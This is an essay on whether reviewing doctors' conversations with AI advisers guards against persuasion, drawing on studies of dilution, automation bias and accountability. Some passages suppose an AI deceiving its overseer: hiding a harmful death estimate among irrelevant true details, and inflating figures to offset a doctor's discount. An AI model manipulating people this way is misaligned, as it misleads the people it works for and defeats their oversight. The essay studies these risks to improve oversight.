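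Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert and to rate how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser. The average grade was 3.0. The rating scale ran from 1 to 11, where 6 meant David was no more or less likely to be an abuser than anyone else. The researchers told the students to answer 3.0 for Robert and 6 for David if they found the information about them useless.

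Everyone received some relevant evidence, such as that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The four conditions differed in what came with it:

- nothing else
- irrelevant facts, for instance that Robert is cheerful and plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month
- contradictory evidence, for instance that the Robert who studies 31 hours finds most of his courses boring
- supporting evidence, for instance that he finds them extremely interesting

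The researchers treated a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of people in a pretest considered it worthless for the prediction. They told half the participants, before they read anything, that they would be interviewed on tape about how they had formed their impressions. They promised the others confidentiality. All the participants wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before each prediction.

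The table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral value.

| Evidence | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory evidence added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting evidence added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

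Irrelevant facts reduced that distance by 45% for grades and 38% for child abuse among the unaccountable students, and by 82% in both cases among the accountable students.

The irrelevant facts must have changed what accountable students thought about Robert and David. If these students had just been playing safe, because a moderate prediction is easier to defend in an interview, they would have stayed closer to the neutral value than the other students in every condition. But they went slightly further from it than the others when they had only relevant evidence, and further again when they had supporting evidence.

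Accountability also didn't make students better at judging which evidence mattered. If it had, they would have responded less to irrelevant facts and more to contradictory evidence, so the gap between the two conditions would have grown. Instead, it shrank from 0.14 to about 0.04 for grades and from 1.30 to 0.20 for child abuse. Accountable students treated irrelevant facts almost as if they were contradictory evidence. Contradictory evidence had already brought predictions close to neutral, so they had little room to respond more strongly to it, but that doesn't explain why irrelevant facts affected them so much.

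They seem to have gone wrong by reading too much into irrelevant facts. In their notes, one student took Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided he must be superficial because he was cheerful. When the evidence included irrelevant facts, accountable students' notes about Robert averaged 2.10 for integrative complexity, compared with 1.50 for the other students' notes. When all the evidence was relevant, the two groups scored about the same (1.35 and 1.40).

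Complexity seems to explain only part of accountability's effect on dilution. When the evidence included irrelevant facts, students with more complex notes made more moderate predictions (r = −0.46 for both Robert and David). But when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the effect of accountability was weaker yet still substantial.

They also raise an objection to calling the effect an error. People rarely mention irrelevant facts, so the students could reasonably assume that the researchers had included the tennis for a reason. The researchers had warned them that the information might be useless, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The same assumption is riskier when the doctor makes it about an AI, because a system trying to persuade her can mention a fact for reasons other than its relevance.

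### How much an irrelevant fact should count

Probability theory gives a definite answer for facts that really are irrelevant. Suppose the doctor is trying to establish whether the survival estimates are too low for poor patients, and initially thinks that either answer is equally likely. She then sees an audit result that is four times as likely if the estimates are too low as if they aren't. This ratio of 4 is the likelihood ratio. To update, she multiplies her odds by it:

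1. Her initial odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50.
2. After the audit, they are 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5 = 0.80.
3. The AI adds five facts that are equally likely either way, such as when the ward opened and how many nurses work there. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds are 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the probability is still 0.80.

Someone who instead averages the evidence, treating the audit as pointing to 0.80 and each of the five facts as pointing to 0.50, gets (0.80 + 5 × 0.50) / 6 = 0.55. The students may not have done this calculation, but their predictions moved in the same direction.

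This could change a decision. If she should act only when she is at least two-thirds sure, 0.80 is enough and 0.55 isn't.

An AI could exploit dilution without saying anything false. Suppose it wants the doctor to accept a lottery that, by an honest estimate, would cause two additional deaths a year. The AI could disclose this estimate among a dozen true but irrelevant details about bed numbers, staffing and the history of the ward. She would see the estimate but give it too little weight. If accountability makes her search every detail for meaning, as it did with the students, she could be easier to mislead this way.

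### AI arguments that contain many claims

AI systems have been more persuasive with long cases than with short ones, although dilution might suggest that a persuader should keep its case short. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies and measured persuasion against a control group, as in the 2026 experiments.

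Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.60 points out of 100, compared with 8.34 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds, moved opinions less than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. If the triage AI works in the same way, its statistics may move the doctor more than its moral reasoning.

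Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across the strategies, the number of claims and the persuasive effect correlated at 0.77, though this estimate is very imprecise (0.09 to 0.99). The researchers varied the strategy rather than the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled conversations could explain part of this. How much participants felt they had learned was also associated with persuasion. A doctor's feeling of being well informed after the conversation is therefore not evidence that the AI was right.

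The AI's claims were often less accurate when it made more of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or roughly seven, would be inaccurate. The average across the experiments was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

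The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason they persuade. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The full set of conditions provides stronger evidence, since the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

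The two experiments are compatible because irrelevant facts and one-sided claims have different effects. Nearly all of the AI's claims appeared to support its case, so they resembled Tetlock and Boettger's supporting evidence, which moved accountable students more than unaccountable ones. Expecting a review could therefore make the doctor more responsive to a long, one-sided argument. This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test accountability and nobody was trying to persuade Tetlock and Boettger's students. A doctor who expects a review might instead check more of the claims and be persuaded less.

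Suppose the AI in the doctor's earlier calculation makes five further claims, and each seems to her 1.5 times as likely if the estimates are too low as if they aren't. Her odds that they are too low rise from 4 to 4 × 1.5⁵, or about 30, and her probability rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If the AI invented all five claims, the probability should have stayed at 0.80. If the claims are true but all repeat one study's finding, they should count once, which gives odds of 6 and a probability of 0.86. To get this right, she needs to know where each claim comes from, which she can't learn just by listing more considerations.

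A hospital could limit the number of claims by having the AI submit a short written case instead of holding a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message for one model and 52% for another. But the written messages still moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, and a doctor reading one couldn't ask for missing information.

### What a complexity score leaves out

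Supporters of integrative complexity have reason to think it measures something valuable. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020) cites research that links higher complexity to less war and terrorism. Complex thinking accompanied better predictions in Tetlock and Kim's personality task, but worse ones when students read about Robert's tennis. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that people need to know when to think complexly and when to think simply.

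A complexity score cannot show whether the doctor made that choice well, and it is even less informative about moral questions. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) scored the complexity of statements Americans made about slavery before the Civil War. Moderates, who would have tolerated slavery in the South or allowed it to spread to new territories, scored highest. Abolitionists and slavery's most committed defenders both scored lower. A reviewer who ranked these people by complexity would have placed those willing to compromise on slavery above those who condemned it outright.

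Simple moral reasoning isn't necessarily better, since the fiercest supporters of slavery also reasoned simply. People who care about several conflicting things have more to reconcile, which may make their writing complex.

Conway and colleagues' test of their scoring software, AutoIC, illustrates the same limit. As they expected, classic philosophy scored higher than political speeches. Fourteen philosophical works averaged 2.60, compared with 2.10 for presidents' State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for ordinary people's essays about their beliefs. This is reasonable evidence that the software detects complex writing. But the works included Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which contradict each other on fundamental questions and so can't both be right, however complex they are.

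People can also write complex texts for show. AutoIC gives every paragraph a base score of 1, then adds points for words and phrases that usually accompany complex thinking. "On the other hand" adds 2 points, about three times the largest increase an unknown audience produced in Tetlock's 1989 experiment on opinions. The doctor could therefore reach 3 by writing that more patients would die under a lottery but that, on the other hand, the ward is short of nurses.

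Scores above 3 are harder to get because AutoIC requires language that connects the considerations, such as "proportional to". A trained reader would also notice that the sentence about nurses is irrelevant to lotteries. But the doctor could ask an AI to write her reasons, and it would probably produce a well-balanced paragraph in seconds.

### How well software agrees with trained scorers

Training people to score complexity takes time, so a hospital with thousands of persuasion records would probably want to score them with software. The experts who wrote the scoring rules were doubtful about this, and *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) quotes their warning that scoring "does not rely on simple content-counting rules". The paper's machine-learning model, which also uses grammatical features, performed almost 25% better than earlier software on the official test for scorers.

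Agreement has improved, but it depends on the method and on how much text the software has.

| Method | Agreement with human scorers |
|---|---|
| LIWC, a general word-counting program | r = 0.14 |
| AutoIC, single paragraphs | r = 0.46 originally, 0.46 to 0.53 in later tests |
| AutoIC, whole documents | r = 0.82 originally, 0.70 in a later test |
| Language-model indicator from 2026 | 0.73 and 0.77 in two collections of texts |

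The last row comes from *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026), which compared an automated indicator with human scores of 155 training paragraphs and 2,344 online comments. The row's figures are intraclass correlations, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. For the online comments, human coders agreed with each other at 0.85 to 0.88, on yet another measure, so the software was probably somewhat less consistent than trained people.

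The researchers calibrated this indicator on texts that people had already scored. Giving a language model the scoring manual may not be enough. In the main part of the same study, which concerned a different trait, two leading models given the full manual matched the expert's rating in only 40% to 45% of cases, while a system the researchers built for the purpose matched it in 86%. Language models can also be unreliable at rating essays in general. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an agreement of only 0.46 between a model's ratings and human ones.

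A correlation of 0.46 means that AutoIC's score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human scores of single paragraphs. That is too little to judge one doctor by one paragraph of reasons. A hospital could more safely compare hundreds of records from before and after it introduces a review, because random scoring errors tend to cancel out. However, if the review teaches doctors to write "on the other hand", the errors won't be random, and scores will rise whether or not the doctors' thinking has become more complex.

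### Testing whether overseers can tell good arguments from bad ones

Even perfect complexity scores would not show whether the doctor accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones. A hospital could test this directly with arguments whose flaws it already knows. Clinicians can agree that an argument relies on a false number or that its conclusion doesn't follow, even if they disagree about whether a lottery is fair, which nobody can prove.

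The hospital could write several sound arguments and make a copy of each with one serious flaw. Doctors would see one version and say whether the argument supports its conclusion. Both versions would recommend the same thing, so a doctor couldn't do well just by liking or disliking lotteries. These invented results show why the hospital would need both versions:

| | Accepts sound arguments | Accepts flawed arguments | Difference |
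|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Review makes doctors more cautious | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Review makes doctors better at finding flaws | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

If the hospital tested only flawed arguments, both kinds of review would look like an improvement. The difference between the columns shows that the more cautious doctors reject more arguments, sound and flawed alike, and are no better at telling them apart.

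The test needs many answers. If one doctor judges 20 sound and 20 flawed arguments, and accepts 80% of the sound ones and 50% of the flawed ones, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points. A hospital could use the test to compare groups of doctors under different kinds of review, but it should be careful about using it to rank individual doctors.

A study could also adapt Tetlock and Boettger's design by adding irrelevant facts to one copy of an argument and real evidence to another. The evidence should change a good overseer's confidence, but the irrelevant facts should barely affect it. This would show directly whether review makes doctors more susceptible to dilution.

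Real persuasion records can provide a similar measure without planted flaws. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A hospital could use similar software to identify the AI's false claims, have someone confirm them, and count how many the doctor questioned. If the AI makes 30 true claims and 10 false ones, and she questions 6 of each, she has questioned 20% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. Her score is the difference, 40 percentage points. A doctor who questions every claim scores zero, because the two percentages are equal.

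This measure is harder to game than complexity, because a doctor can improve her score only by working out which claims are likely to be false. But it doesn't cover doubts she checks privately or facts the AI leaves out. To catch omissions, the hospital could list, before each conversation, the questions she needs answered to decide on the proposal, such as how many additional patients would die. The reviewer would then check whether she got the answers and whether they were correct.

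## Whether accountability protects people from machine advice

A hospital could test whether doctors who expect a review question more of an AI's false claims than doctors who don't. Psychologists began running simpler tests in the 1990s, using flight simulators and short automated messages. Students relied less blindly on the machine when they expected to answer for their accuracy, but similar demands made no significant difference among professional pilots.

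### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two mistakes people make with automated aids. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradicting information.

The doctor makes an omission error if the AI never mentions the additional deaths a lottery would cause and she doesn't think to ask. She makes a commission error if she accepts the lottery because the AI tells her that the survival estimates are too low for poor patients, even though the hospital's audit shows they aren't.

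In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students worked at a simulated flight display. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

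Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the events weren't hard to spot. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

They even underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time. So a doctor who says she is sceptical of AI won't necessarily notice when it is wrong.

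But students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without it. If accountability had made them ignore the aid, they would probably have done worse.

### Students who expected to answer for their accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), students in a flight simulation showed less of this bias when they knew before starting that they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students also checked the aid's recommendations more.

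These students probably benefited from knowing what they would have to answer for. If the doctor hears only that someone will review the exchange, she may not know whether the reviewer cares about accuracy, speed or the hospital's budget.

In a 2017 experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the experiment found no such difference among accountable students. This is encouraging because people need the most protection when the advice is worst. However, each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable ones.

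Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, says that the researchers in both experiments were present as authority figures, and therefore tested accountability without one. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a journal article about an experiment of the same size and design, reports that the accountable participants shared more with the AI and took more time.

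A doctor who expects to explain how she worked with an AI may want to show that she cooperated, and this could make her less willing to challenge it. If she shares more with the AI, that doesn't mean she is checking it.

### Pilots and recruiters

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern among both students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

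This doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors. The researchers found the link among the pilots in a post hoc analysis. Being careful may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. A pilot who remembers checking everything may also be more willing to say afterwards that she felt accountable.

Imposing accountability on pilots may have failed because they already answer to airlines, regulators and accident investigators throughout their careers. Another set of questions after a simulated flight may not have added much. The same could be true of a senior doctor who has defended her decisions to colleagues and families for decades.

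The pilots' results could also mean that telling people they are accountable isn't enough. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The ratings contained three deliberate errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

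Everyone received basic instructions. Some participants also read that they needed to check the ratings and that similar systems make errors. Others read that data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
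|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of responsibility (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

Participants who were told they were responsible felt more responsible but didn't check significantly more. The warning increased checking, at least on some measures. Neither instruction significantly improved the choice of applicants, though participants who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 with basic instructions). So if a hospital asked its doctors whether a warning had helped them, they might overestimate its effect.

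The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of responsibility. The confidence interval for the first job ranges from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more. Participants with basic instructions already chose about four of the five suitable applicants, so there was little room for improvement. As Kupfer and colleagues point out, people in experiments tend to expect evaluation anyway, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

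Still, the warning worked better than the reminder of responsibility, perhaps because it gave participants a specific reason to check. The hospital could likewise tell the doctor what the AI tends to get wrong, such as figures on poverty and survival. This would take one paragraph and wouldn't require a reviewer.

The results also suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on surveys of how accountable its doctors feel. Kupfer and colleagues' participants felt more responsible but didn't check significantly more. In Wilkins's experiment, the accountable participants behaved differently but didn't report being significantly more prepared to justify themselves.

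### Experiments with AI advice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually describe the problem as over-reliance (accepting incorrect AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that how often people agree with an AI can't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results even if they can't recognise its errors.

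*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail participants saw with AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. With the most detailed display, participants accepted 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8% in the first version, but also 64.6% of the incorrect advice, up from 56.2%. The gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed (from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points), so participants accepted more advice without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

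Participants' accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, but only because most of the advice was correct. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time and participants had accepted its advice at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen from about 50% to 46%.

Written explanations can also make people more likely to accept bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with or without suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. Its written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the material did not. The tutors did somewhat better than the online participants, but even they had an over-reliance rate of 66% when they saw only the AI's label, compared with 76% for the others. (Some of them would presumably have made the same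 mistakes without the AI.)

These experiments didn't test accountability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes closer, because some participants received rewards for accuracy. Across five experiments, access to AI advice nearly eliminated willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

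When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked the AI for advice less often, suspended judgment somewhat more often and answered more accurately. But they still suspended judgment far less often than people who had no access to the AI. The researchers see a parallel with the accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, although they didn't record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. Getting a reward for the right answer also differs from explaining an answer to a reviewer.

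For the doctor, suspending judgment would mean referring the proposal to the ethics committee. In Green, Visser and Tetlock's free-trade experiment, people who faced conflicting audiences tried to pass the decision on. AI advice seems to have the opposite effect, since it makes people more willing to commit to an answer. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger if the doctor had both conflicting audiences and AI advice.

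### Separating blame, monitoring and the right to challenge

A trial registered in March 2026 should help to separate the effects of different parts of accountability. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan two experiments with about 400 online participants each. Participants forecast demand for products, most of them with the help of an AI tool. In the first experiment, some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is responsible. The second experiment separates three components:

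- **Liability:** who bears the blame for an error
- **Auditability:** whether anyone monitors performance
- **Contestability:** whether the user can challenge the AI's output

One main outcome is weight on advice, which measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first predicts that a shop will sell 40 units. The AI predicts 80, and she changes her forecast to 60. Her weight on advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 40 and 1 if she switched to 80. The measure is undefined if the AI also predicts 40, because the denominator is zero, so the researchers will treat such cases as missing.

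Dharanikota and Ilango also measure forecast error, because weight on advice doesn't measure whether she was right to move toward the AI's forecast. If the shop sells 80 units, her forecast of 60 is 25% too low, and she should have trusted the AI more. But she should have ignored the AI if the shop sells 40, because her forecast is then 50% too high.

An AI can steer a forecaster who always gives its advice the same weight. If her own estimate is 40 and she always moves halfway to the AI's prediction, the AI can get her to forecast 80 by predicting 120. Similarly, if a doctor halves all of the AI's figures, the AI can cancel the discount by doubling them.

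The trial had no published results when it was registered, and the registry lists it as ongoing, with an end date in December 2027. According to the registration, the analysis plan was set out before data collection, but the intervention started in January 2026, more than two months before the trial was registered. A paper on the results should explain this discrepancy.

The second experiment concerns sales forecasts, not moral arguments, but it could still be useful to a hospital. If auditability reduces excessive reliance even without liability, the hospital could review the doctor's transcripts without threatening to hold her liable. If contestability has the largest effect, giving her an easy way to challenge the AI's figures might be better.

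### AI advice as a justification

The AI's replies also give the doctor a ready-made defence for accepting the lottery, so she could be more likely to accept it if she has to justify her decision.

Barber, Heath and Odean (2003), in *Good Reasons Sell*, found a similar pattern when they compared individual investors with investment clubs, whose members have to justify their suggestions to one another. Both favoured stocks that were easy to justify, such as those of companies on a list of the most admired firms, but the clubs favoured them more strongly. Choosing stocks this way didn't lead to better returns. Clubs and individuals differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that having to justify choices caused the difference.

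People may also feel less responsible when a machine recommends a decision. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that decision aids, particularly in military systems, can act as a "moral buffer" between users and the harm they cause. The risk is greater if users see the interface as a legitimate authority. This is a design argument, not an experimental result, but it applies well to an AI that presents itself as an expert on ethics.

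Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which American judges deciding bail received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made them more lenient in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public will notice, but the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. The results fit this explanation, though it is hard to observe directly whether a judge was thinking about her reputation.

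The judges would be right to expect some protection if people blame decision-makers less for following a machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults acting as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor who harmed a patient by accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not give her similar protection.

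A lottery is a non-standard proposal, so this result suggests that refusing it may not be the safe choice for the doctor. She might expect the existing rule to protect her, but a reviewer could ask why she kept it after the AI had explained what was wrong with it. In the earlier threshold example, the prospect of that question would make her accept at a lower threshold.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. In both studies, participants judged hypothetical cases in which harm had already occurred. A professional reviewer who reads the whole exchange may be more forgiving, especially if the AI has a record of false alarms.

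Accepting the AI's advice also carries some risk for the doctor. If the outcome is bad, a reviewer may decide that her job was to catch the AI's mistakes, even if she had good reasons to trust it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla consider it unclear, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, whether people respond to an algorithm's accuracy as they would to a human adviser's, particularly when a decision involves more accountability, as financial reporting does. So the AI's advice might be a weaker excuse than a respected colleague's.

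The hospital could make the excuse less useful by announcing that "the AI recommended it" doesn't count as a reason. But the doctor could still repeat the AI's argument in her own words, and if it had convinced her, she would be telling the truth. The reviewer could ask her which of the AI's claims she had checked, which is harder to answer by paraphrasing the AI.

### Short alerts and long moral arguments

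In a cockpit, people can miss a problem because they are looking at something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, says that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Skitka's students were using a joystick throughout the experiment, which took most of their attention. Accountability could have helped them just by getting them to look at the gauges more often.

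The doctor is already paying attention to the AI, so if she makes a mistake, it may be because she found a bad argument convincing. Greater effort might help her find the flaw, but it might also lead her to give too much weight to irrelevant details, as accountable students did in the dilution experiment.

The doctor also has no gauge that shows whether a lottery is fair, although she can check some of the AI's factual claims against the hospital's records. The automation experiments are therefore much more relevant to her factual checks than to her final moral judgment. Even the definition of a commission error is hard to apply to that judgment, because the definition requires other information that contradicts the AI.

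A moral adviser can also appeal to what the listener cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's measured values favoured, for reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

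People most often chose to get advice from the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, which received 40% of their choices. This makes sense if they wanted to be challenged. It also means the doctor may be open to an AI that starts from her concern for neglected patients and ends with a proposal she would otherwise have rejected.

However, people can choose an adviser without accepting its advice. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, facts moved people more than appeals to their values. Participants in Park and colleagues' study were more cautious when the AI had more control. They picked no chatbot in 12% of choices when they would only consult it, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The doctor keeps the final decision, so she may be less cautious than someone who hands it over to the AI.

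### How directly the experiments test recorded AI persuasion

The closest experiments each include part of the doctor's situation.

| Experiment | Form of advice | Accountability | Could researchers identify the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Short automated instructions | For overall performance or accuracy | Yes |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Ratings on a dashboard | Responsibility, with questions about reasoning expected | Yes |
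| *AI Knows Best?* | Suggestions, some with written reasoning | Not tested | Yes |
| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | AI answers | Not tested, but some rewards for accuracy | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Short moral advice | Not tested | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Long conversations | Not tested | Only for factual claims |

None of these experiments tested whether people judge an AI's extended moral argument better when told that a reviewer will read it, so they provide only indirect evidence about recorded AI persuasion. The student experiments give some reason to expect that the doctor would check more facts if she had to answer for their accuracy, but much less reason to expect that she would resist a bad moral argument whose facts are correct.

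A direct test could use the pairs of sound and flawed arguments described earlier, with an AI defending each one in conversation. Researchers could randomly assign participants to a private conversation, a recorded conversation, or a recorded conversation that an unknown reviewer will read and ask them about. If the review worked as Tetlock hopes, participants would accept fewer flawed arguments without rejecting sound ones more often.

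Such a test would have to be much larger than the experiments on automation. Suppose people accept 80% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones in private, and a review reduces their acceptance of flawed arguments to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 2,500 people across the private and reviewed conditions, if each person judged one argument. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more people than that online, but 2,500 intensive-care doctors would be hard to find. A smaller number of doctors could judge several arguments each, but they might soon realise that some contain deliberate flaws and start looking for them.

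## Whether reviewers judge the reasoning or the result

Unlike researchers who plant flaws in arguments, the hospital's reviewer doesn't know which arguments a doctor should have rejected. He can judge how the doctor reached her decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Psychologists have mostly recommended process accountability, but later experiments have weakened the case for it.

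### Why process accountability became the usual recommendation

The simplest argument for process accountability is that it is fairer, because people control how they decide but only partly control what happens afterwards. If a severe flu season follows the doctor's decision to accept the lottery, more patients will die however well she reasoned. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the worry that judging people by results rewards and punishes them for luck.

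People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, which cost the company money. A doctor whose reviewer counts deaths on her ward might similarly transfer dying patients to another ward.

Psychologists have also argued that process accountability improves thinking. One theory is that answering for results causes harmful stress, while answering for the process reassures people that they will be safe if they use a defensible method. Sluga found only one study that measured stress, and stress was similar under both kinds of accountability. A better-supported theory is that process accountability makes people consider information more thoroughly, but the evidence for it is mixed too.

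Government Executive's *How to Escape From Your Bad Decisions* (2013) advised managers to ask employees to explain their decision processes long before the results are known. A 2007 directive for US intelligence analysts, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce, lists eight standards. Seven concern how analysts reason and present their work, such as whether they describe the quality of their sources. Only the last concerns whether their judgments are accurate, and it includes a warning that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

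### The experiments behind the recommendation

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to stop people from investing more in a losing project. Participants who expected to be judged on their decision process committed fewer additional resources than those who expected to be judged on the result. This is plausible, because someone judged on the result can save her reputation only if the project recovers, while someone judged on her reasoning can stop the project and explain why.

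Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, asked people to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Process accountability led to more accurate estimates than outcome accountability. They were also better calibrated, meaning things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time.

However, Sluga points out that the outcome-accountable participants were competing for a prize that went to the five most accurate, which may have encouraged them to gamble. We can see why from the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy that adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

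Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that someone supports a policy. She can report 70%, or gamble by reporting 100%:

| Report | Score if she is right | Score if she is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

The honest report has the better expected score, but only the gamble can give her a perfect score, which she may need to finish in the top five. So the prize could have made people less accurate even if being accountable for results does not. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also excluded a relatively large number of outcome-accountable participants who failed a check on the instructions, which could have biased the comparison.

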